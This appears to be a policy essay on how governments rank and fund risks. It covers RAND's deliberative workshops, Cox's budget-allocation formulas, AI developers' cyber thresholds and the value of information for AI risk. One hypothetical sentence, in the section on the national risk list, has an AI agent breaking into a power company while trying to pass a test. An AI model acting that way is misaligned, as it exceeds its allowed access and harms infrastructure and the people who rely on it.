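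Influenza came first, followed by hurricanes and earthquakes. Anthrax and cyber attacks came last. Participants agreed with one another more by the end. RAND measured this with the average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in Pittsburgh. In the other two groups it rose to 0.54, from 0.44 in one and 0.15 in the other.

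Participants' first rankings helped to predict their final ones even after RAND controlled for the group's ranking, so they hadn't just copied the group. This was a concern because people in a group may give in to its most confident member. When asked whether they would approve of a real organisation using the rankings in its decisions, participants gave an average answer of 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 6.

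The groups disagreed most about nuclear terrorism, which one group ranked first and another sixth. Some participants thought such an attack very unlikely because only a state had ever used nuclear weapons. Others thought that terrorists would eventually get a nuclear weapon. They disagreed about how likely an attack was, so discussing its severity further could not have resolved the disagreement.

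### The same hazards in a national survey

RAND also asked a nationally representative internet panel of 528 Americans to rank the ten hazards in May 2013. Respondents saw a short description and a table of data, but they did not discuss the hazards and could not revise their answers. The table here gives the average rank of each hazard, where 1 is the greatest concern.

| Hazard | Workshops | National survey |
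|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricanes | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquakes | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Tornadoes | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist bombings | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Industrial chemical accident | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Oil spills | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Anthrax attack | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyber attack | 9.2 | 5.0 |

Survey respondents were much more worried about deliberate attacks. Bombings ranked first, and cyber attacks rose from last place to fourth. The respondents also disagreed more with one another, so most averages are close to the middle.

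The workshop rankings followed the data more closely than the survey rankings did. Their correlation with average annual deaths was 0.83, compared with 0.35 in the survey, and their correlation with average economic damage was 0.87, compared with 0.14. Survey respondents also tended to rank a hazard higher if they had been exposed to it, by almost three places for hurricanes. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), a paper on the comparison, concludes that the deliberative method produces more informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

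That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. The survey began three weeks after two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon, whereas the workshops took place months earlier. The bombing may explain part of the survey respondents' concern about explosives. The two groups also came from different populations. To isolate the effect of deliberation, researchers would have to randomly assign people from one sample to a workshop or a questionnaire in the same month.

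Departing from the data is not always a bias. Someone might accept that bombings kill fewer people than hurricanes and still think the state has a greater duty to prevent murder than to prevent storm damage. A ranking that follows the summaries closely will also repeat their mistakes. Cyber attacks came last partly because the summary gave them an average of no deaths a year. With a different estimate, the same careful participants might have ranked them differently.

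A rank order also doesn't show how far apart the risks are. The first risk on a list could be slightly worse than the second or 1,000 times worse. Officials at Homeland Security had this problem when they ranked threats that cross the border, such as drugs, disease and terrorism, without time for a full multi-criteria analysis. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how they added a step that turned the order into a ratio scale, on which a risk with a score of 80 counts as twice as serious as one with 40. This let them pick out the risks that scored well above the rest. The distances between the scores are still judgements rather than measurements.

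### RAND's national risk characterization

Homeland Security later asked RAND for a method it could repeat every few years, after Congress's auditors complained that the department's 2014 strategic review did not document its methods well enough for anyone to check the results. The resulting report, *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018), describes a procedure based on the early steps of deliberative ranking. Analysts select the threats and hazards, select the attributes, collect data, and summarize each risk in a standard format.

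The final list has 28 entries, including wildfire, volcanoes, human trafficking and counterfeit goods. To be included, a risk had to come from outside the department, relate to its priorities, fall within its responsibilities and be able to do significant harm. It also had to be an event or lasting problem in its own right, not something that only changes other risks. Willis and colleagues give climate change as an example of what this rule excludes, because it affects the country through floods and hurricanes, which are already on the list.

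The rule prevents one kind of double counting, and it would also apply to much AI misuse. Hacking with AI would go under the three cyber entries, and terrorists' use of AI to make a pathogen would go under biological attack. AI accidents fit the list less well. Its entry for critical infrastructure failures covers only those caused by human error or age. If an AI agent broke into a power company while trying to pass a test, the break-in would not clearly match that entry. It would not be a cyber attack in the usual sense either, because no person intended it.

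Willis and colleagues also tried to avoid counting one harm under two attributes. They wanted the set to be complete but as short as possible, and they settled on ten attributes. Seven describe harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, public confidence in safety, economic damage, disruption of infrastructure, environmental damage, and disruption of essential government functions. The other three describe uncertainty: how often the event happens, how predictable it is, and how precise the estimates are.

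The procedure makes the judgements easier to repeat and question, but it doesn't remove them. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries involve considerable subjective input and that they couldn't fill all the gaps in the data. Outsiders can read the method but not the summaries, which are for official use only. The procedure also doesn't produce a ranking, so officials still have to weigh the attributes, through a deliberative exercise or some other way.

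### What a ranking that includes AI would need

RAND reports that researchers have tested deliberative ranking with more than 200 risk managers and 100 members of the public, in the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. The exercises RAND lists covered health and safety, the environment and homeland security, but not AI.

Ordinary surveys do include AI. Researchers at the Australian National University asked more than 12,000 Australians about 15 threats that could arise over the next decade, and respondents rated the weaponisation of AI as the most serious, ahead of a severe economic crisis and disruption to critical supplies. It is not known whether AI would stay first after six hours of reading and discussion. Cyber attacks ranked much lower in RAND's workshops than in its survey, but the workshop participants had summaries that put the harm fairly low.

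The organisers of a ranking exercise that includes AI risks would first have to write the list of risks. One reasonable approach would be to count AI misuse under cyber, biological and other attacks, and to list AI accidents and systemic dependence on AI separately. The summary for cyber attack could then show the expected harm with and without AI, so that participants could see how much harm AI adds without counting it twice. Each summary would also need to state its date and the period it covers, because an average over many past years is a poor guide to a technology that changes within months.

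The estimate of deaths would cause the most trouble, because on this attribute alone AI could rank first or close to last, depending on whose estimate the organisers used. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that comes to about 17,000 expected American deaths a year, more than four times the figure for pandemic influenza in Lundberg and Willis's table. The tournament's experts gave a 3% chance, which comes to about 130,000 deaths a year. A sceptic who put the chance at one in a million would get about four, fewer than for industrial chemical accidents.

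They should therefore give several estimates, with the reasons for each, and record what participants believed as well as how they ranked the risks. They would also need more than three groups, including AI specialists, specialists on other hazards and members of the public, and should not recruit them mainly through organisations that campaign about AI. If the groups disagreed about AI as much as RAND's groups disagreed about nuclear terrorism, an average rank would be of little use. The recorded beliefs would at least show whether the groups disagreed about the chance of a disaster or about how much weight an unlikely disaster deserves.

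## Should the highest-ranked risk get the most resources?

A ranking of risks shows which dangers are largest, but someone with a budget also needs to know what the money would achieve. Suppose that a government has $100 million to spend on one of two risks:

| | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Reduction that $100 million would buy | 1% | 30% |
| Loss avoided | $100 million | $300 million |

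X is ten times as large as Y, but the money does three times as much good if the government spends it on Y. X becomes the better choice for the next $100 million if the cheap measures against Y have run out and more spending on Y would avoid only another $50 million in losses.

The National Academies' *Ranking Hazardous-Waste Sites for Remedial Action* (1994) distinguishes ranking sites from setting priorities for cleanup, and notes that most analytic systems at the time only gave each site a score. In the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Simon Harwood of Cranfield University asked British lawmakers whether a risk in the worst corner of the risk matrix is really a risk if it is easy to mitigate.

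A risk can also rank low because money is already being spent to reduce it. If a flood barrier costs £10 million a year and reduces the expected loss from £200 million to £5 million, flooding may look like a minor risk. A government that cut the barrier's budget for that reason would save at most £10 million a year, and the expected loss could rise back towards £200 million.

### What priority scores leave out

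*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) used simulations to compare several formulas for dividing a limited budget among many risks. Simple scores, such as probability times impact, sometimes achieved only 60% of the risk reduction that the best possible allocation of the same money would have achieved. Ranking possible measures for reducing risk by their risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%.

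For example, an organisation might be able to spend a £10 million budget either on removing its largest risk, which has an expected loss of £10 million, or on removing five smaller risks, which have expected losses of £4 million each and cost £2 million each to remove. Removing the largest risk would avoid £10 million in expected losses, while removing the five smaller ones would avoid £20 million.

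Cox's better rule did less well with the smallest budgets, which pay for very few measures. For example, a £6 million measure that avoids £9 million in losses has a better ratio of losses avoided to cost than a £10 million measure that avoids £12 million. But someone with exactly £10 million, and no other use for the £4 million left after buying the first measure, should buy the second.

These simulations assumed that the measures don't affect one another. In practice, one measure often reduces several risks. Suppose a hospital can spend £1 million on better backups, which would avoid £600,000 of expected losses from each of four causes: hackers, faulty AI agents, fire and flooding. A specialised measure for each cause would cost the same and avoid £1 million of expected losses. If the measures are ranked separately for each cause, backups come second every time, although their total benefit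 of £2.4 million is by far the largest.

Measures can also fail together. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that choosing from the top of a priority list doesn't maximise the benefit when the measures' uncertain effects are correlated. For example, two measures might rely on the same software for detecting AI misuse, which has a 50% chance of working. Each avoids £10 million if it does. A third measure, staff training, has a separate 50% chance of avoiding £9 million. With money for two measures, choosing the top two gives an expected benefit of £10 million and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Replacing one of them with training lowers the expected benefit to £9.5 million but halves the chance of achieving nothing, which many governments would prefer. Cox recommends methods similar to those investors use to choose a whole portfolio.

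Risks from attackers who adapt need yet another calculation. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, proposed models in which the defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence. Suppose terrorists will attack once, wherever they can do the most damage, and an attack would cost £100 million at an unprotected airport or £60 million at an unprotected station. If the government spends its whole budget on the airport and makes it completely safe, the terrorists will attack the station and cause £60 million of damage. If protection is proportional to spending, the government can limit the damage to £37.5 million at either place by spending 62.5% of the budget on the airport and 37.5% on the station. Splitting the budget this way is therefore better than spending it all on the airport, even though the airport is the larger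 risk.

### The most reduction for the money

According to Cox's ratio, decision-makers should buy the measures that reduce expected loss most per dollar. The case for this rule is strong because moving money to a programme where each dollar prevents more deaths saves lives at no extra cost. Anyone who refuses to move it has to explain what justifies losing those lives.

The rule is hard to apply to AI because it requires estimates of both the risk and what each measure would achieve. When the Delphi panel of 272 experts considered "pragmatic mitigations", its estimates fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. This suggests where action might help, but the scenario didn't include the cost of the measures, so nobody can calculate a ratio of benefit to cost from it.

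The rule may also favour harms that are easy to count. A bank can compare fraud losses before and after it buys a new filter. Nobody can make that comparison for a measure against loss of control over AI, and an official who must defend every figure may choose the filter for that reason alone. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) suggests limiting this problem by using a very simple numerical estimate, reviewed by experienced managers, instead of a ranking with labels such as "high". If even that is impossible, Rozell would rely on informal expert judgement, because it is at least openly subjective.

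### Limits that trigger action

A risk threshold avoids the comparison. Thresholds suit decisions about whether to do something that causes a risk, such as releasing an AI model. They also let a company decide what it would do before it has a finished product and customers waiting for it.

Thresholds work only if someone has to act when a risk reaches them. Suzanne Raine, a lecturer at Cambridge, told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that Britain manages terrorism comparatively well because a dedicated body monitors the threat and can issue a formal warning that others must respond to. For many other risks, she said, officials write papers and send them to each other, and it is unclear who decides whether to act.

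AI developers' safety frameworks contain the most detailed thresholds for AI. Jackson and colleagues compared those for cyber attacks in January 2026:

| Developer | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
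| Google | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, "High" | Gives people with low to medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks |
| Meta | Makes particular outcomes possible, such as large-scale fraud |
| xAI | None yet for cyber attacks; relies on the model refusing harmful requests |

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had set no cyber threshold. Google's wording comes closest to expected loss, but Google does not quantify "severe". Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so a company can tell when it is approaching one.

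One of these thresholds has since led OpenAI to restrict a model, which it still released. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical" and would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

A developer can also change its own rules, as Anthropic did when it replaced its framework in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's position is understandable if a more careless rival would take its place, but a threshold no longer guarantees action if it depends on what competitors do.

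Governments have turned some of these voluntary practices into duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further by naming four risks that its signatories must assess for their most advanced models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
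- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines from August 2026.

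The EU list prioritises four risks without ranking them, so a company can't neglect loss of control because cyber attacks seem more likely. Being on the list matters most, and dependence on a shared provider isn't on it. A developer might identify that dependence as an additional risk, but it has less reason to look for a danger that comes largely from its own commercial success.

Unlike cost-effectiveness, thresholds don't account for harm just below the limit. If regulators allowed each model to add up to $1 billion of expected losses a year, ten companies could each release a model that added $900 million without breaking the rule. If these losses simply added up, the total would be $9 billion a year.

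### Choices that work in many futures

Both rules need some estimate of the risk. Robust decision-making is meant for cases where analysts can't agree on one. They describe several possible futures, estimate how each policy would perform in every one, and look for a policy with acceptable results in all or most of them.

This invented table shows a country's total losses, including the cost of the policy, in billions of pounds:

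| Policy | AI changes little | AI misuse grows quickly | A major AI provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new spending | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Programme against AI misuse | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| Backups and manual procedures | 3 | 9 | 8 |

If the futures have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the misuse programme has the lowest expected loss, at £3.6 billion, and backups have the highest, at £4.15 billion. If the probabilities are 70%, 15% and 15%, backups have the lowest, at £4.65 billion. Ranking the policies by expected loss is therefore not much use, because so little is known about the probabilities. But the loss with backups never exceeds £9 billion, while each of the other policies could lead to a loss of at least £20 billion. A government that could not accept a loss above £10 billion would choose backups whatever the probabilities.

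Critics can fairly say that this shifts the argument to which futures belong on the list. Including a future in which AI kills everyone may leave no acceptable policy, while omitting it treats its probability as zero. Rozell mentions robust methods that aim for the greatest resilience as a possible answer to terrorists who learn from our assessments, but warns that maximising resilience is complex and has its own difficulties.

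American proposals for AI policy follow similar reasoning. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) recommends that the federal government improve its ability to monitor AI, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. These abilities would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, and they would not commit the government to strict rules it might later regret. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already taken some steps in this direction, but Egan and colleagues thought many of its initiatives still needed legal authority, detailed rules and money.

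### Preparing for consequences that risks share

Emergency planners sometimes don't need to know which risk will happen. Harwood gave the lawmakers the example of satellite navigation, which stock exchanges and cash machines use to keep time. A hostile state could destroy the satellites, or a solar storm could disable them. A register lists these as two risks, but a bank needs the same backup source of time for both.

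The UK applies this idea to the whole register. The UK Government says it keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that can help in any emergency. The main reason, according to the Cabinet Office, is that no assessment will ever identify every possible risk. Plans for mass casualties or a loss of essential services also work when nobody listed the cause. This matters for AI because its accidents can be unfamiliar. Jarvis adds that such general capabilities can help when several emergencies happen at once.

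*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a report on the plan's first year, describes mostly general measures, including new chief resilience officers for five local areas. It discusses AI as one of the country's longer-term challenges and gives the example of deepfakes that reduce trust in public institutions. The Cabinet Office promises to "continue to explore the challenges these evolving risks could present".

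General preparation has limits, and the plan includes exceptions to it. The government has a separate strategy for biological security, with a target date of 2030, and has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. Stockpiled beds help after almost any disaster, but detecting a new virus early or producing a vaccine for it requires specialised work. Stopping a runaway AI system probably does too. Preparing for consequences also would not work for a catastrophe that leaves few people to respond.

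### Small chances of enormous harm

The hardest disagreement about spending on AI is about this last kind of catastrophe. Suppose a $1 billion programme would reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by 1% of its current value. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 800,000 and the programme prevents 8,000 of them. At the American value of about $13 million per life, the benefit is $104 billion. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above roughly one in a million. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is thousands of times higher than that.

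Sceptics need only argue that nobody can tell whether the chance is below one in a million. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, a change in wording moved the public's median estimate of extinction from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 20 million. If the chance from AI were 1 in 10 million, the programme's benefit would fall to $104 million, about a tenth of its cost. Sceptics also point out that the same arithmetic would justify spending on almost any imagined disaster if it were large enough.

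People who favour the spending reply that not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is tiny. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 1 in 1,000, and a 90% chance that the risk is practically zero. The average is 1 in 10,000, so the programme still looks excellent. To reject it on these grounds, a sceptic would have to be almost certain that the pessimists are wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who would spend nothing, although the 10% is also a guess.

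The programme's effect may be a bigger problem than the probability, because no record of past successes supports even a 1% reduction in the danger. Restrictions on careful companies could backfire by helping careless ones. If the programme were as likely to raise the danger by 1% as to lower it by 1%, its expected benefit would be zero, however many lives were at stake. Enormous potential harm therefore justifies a large budget only if there is reason to think the money would help. That reason is easier to give for specific measures than for AI safety spending in general. Laboratory security, for example, would also reduce ordinary accidents.

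### Paying to find out

If a decision depends on something unknown, it can be worth spending resources to learn more before making it. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision from learning something.

Suppose a defence against AI-designed pathogens costs $10 billion. There is a 10% chance that the threat is serious, in which case the defence avoids $60 billion of losses, and otherwise it avoids nothing. The expected saving is $6 billion, so a government that relied on expected loss would not buy it. A perfect test would let the government buy the defence only when the threat is serious, for a net gain of $50 billion. There is a 10% chance of that gain, so the test is worth up to $5 billion.

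Real tests make mistakes. If this one detects a serious threat 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the threat isn't serious, there is a 17% chance of an alarm. The government would buy the defence after an alarm, so the test is worth $3.1 billion (0.08 × $60 billion − 0.17 × $10 billion). A test that would not change the decision has no value for this purpose.

By this standard, a larger version of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues looks worth funding. The first trial's pooled estimate was compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it, and these two effects would justify very different safeguards. Funding work on a more precise estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 would be less useful, because nobody knows how to produce one.

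Egan and colleagues want the US government to pay for this kind of knowledge through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. A few companies hold much of the relevant expertise. They share information voluntarily and may share less as the disadvantages of doing so grow. Egan and colleagues therefore propose preparing a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case the voluntary system fails.

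Research is only a partial answer because it takes time. In the example, suppose the test takes a year and a defence started a year late would avoid $40 billion instead of $60 billion. The test's value then falls to $1.5 billion. If a late defence would avoid only $20 billion, even an alarm would not justify buying it, and the test would be worthless. Governments can reduce this problem by doing slow preparatory work while the research continues. Egan and colleagues recommend drafting responses to particular AI emergencies in advance, so that officials can act quickly if the evidence arrives.
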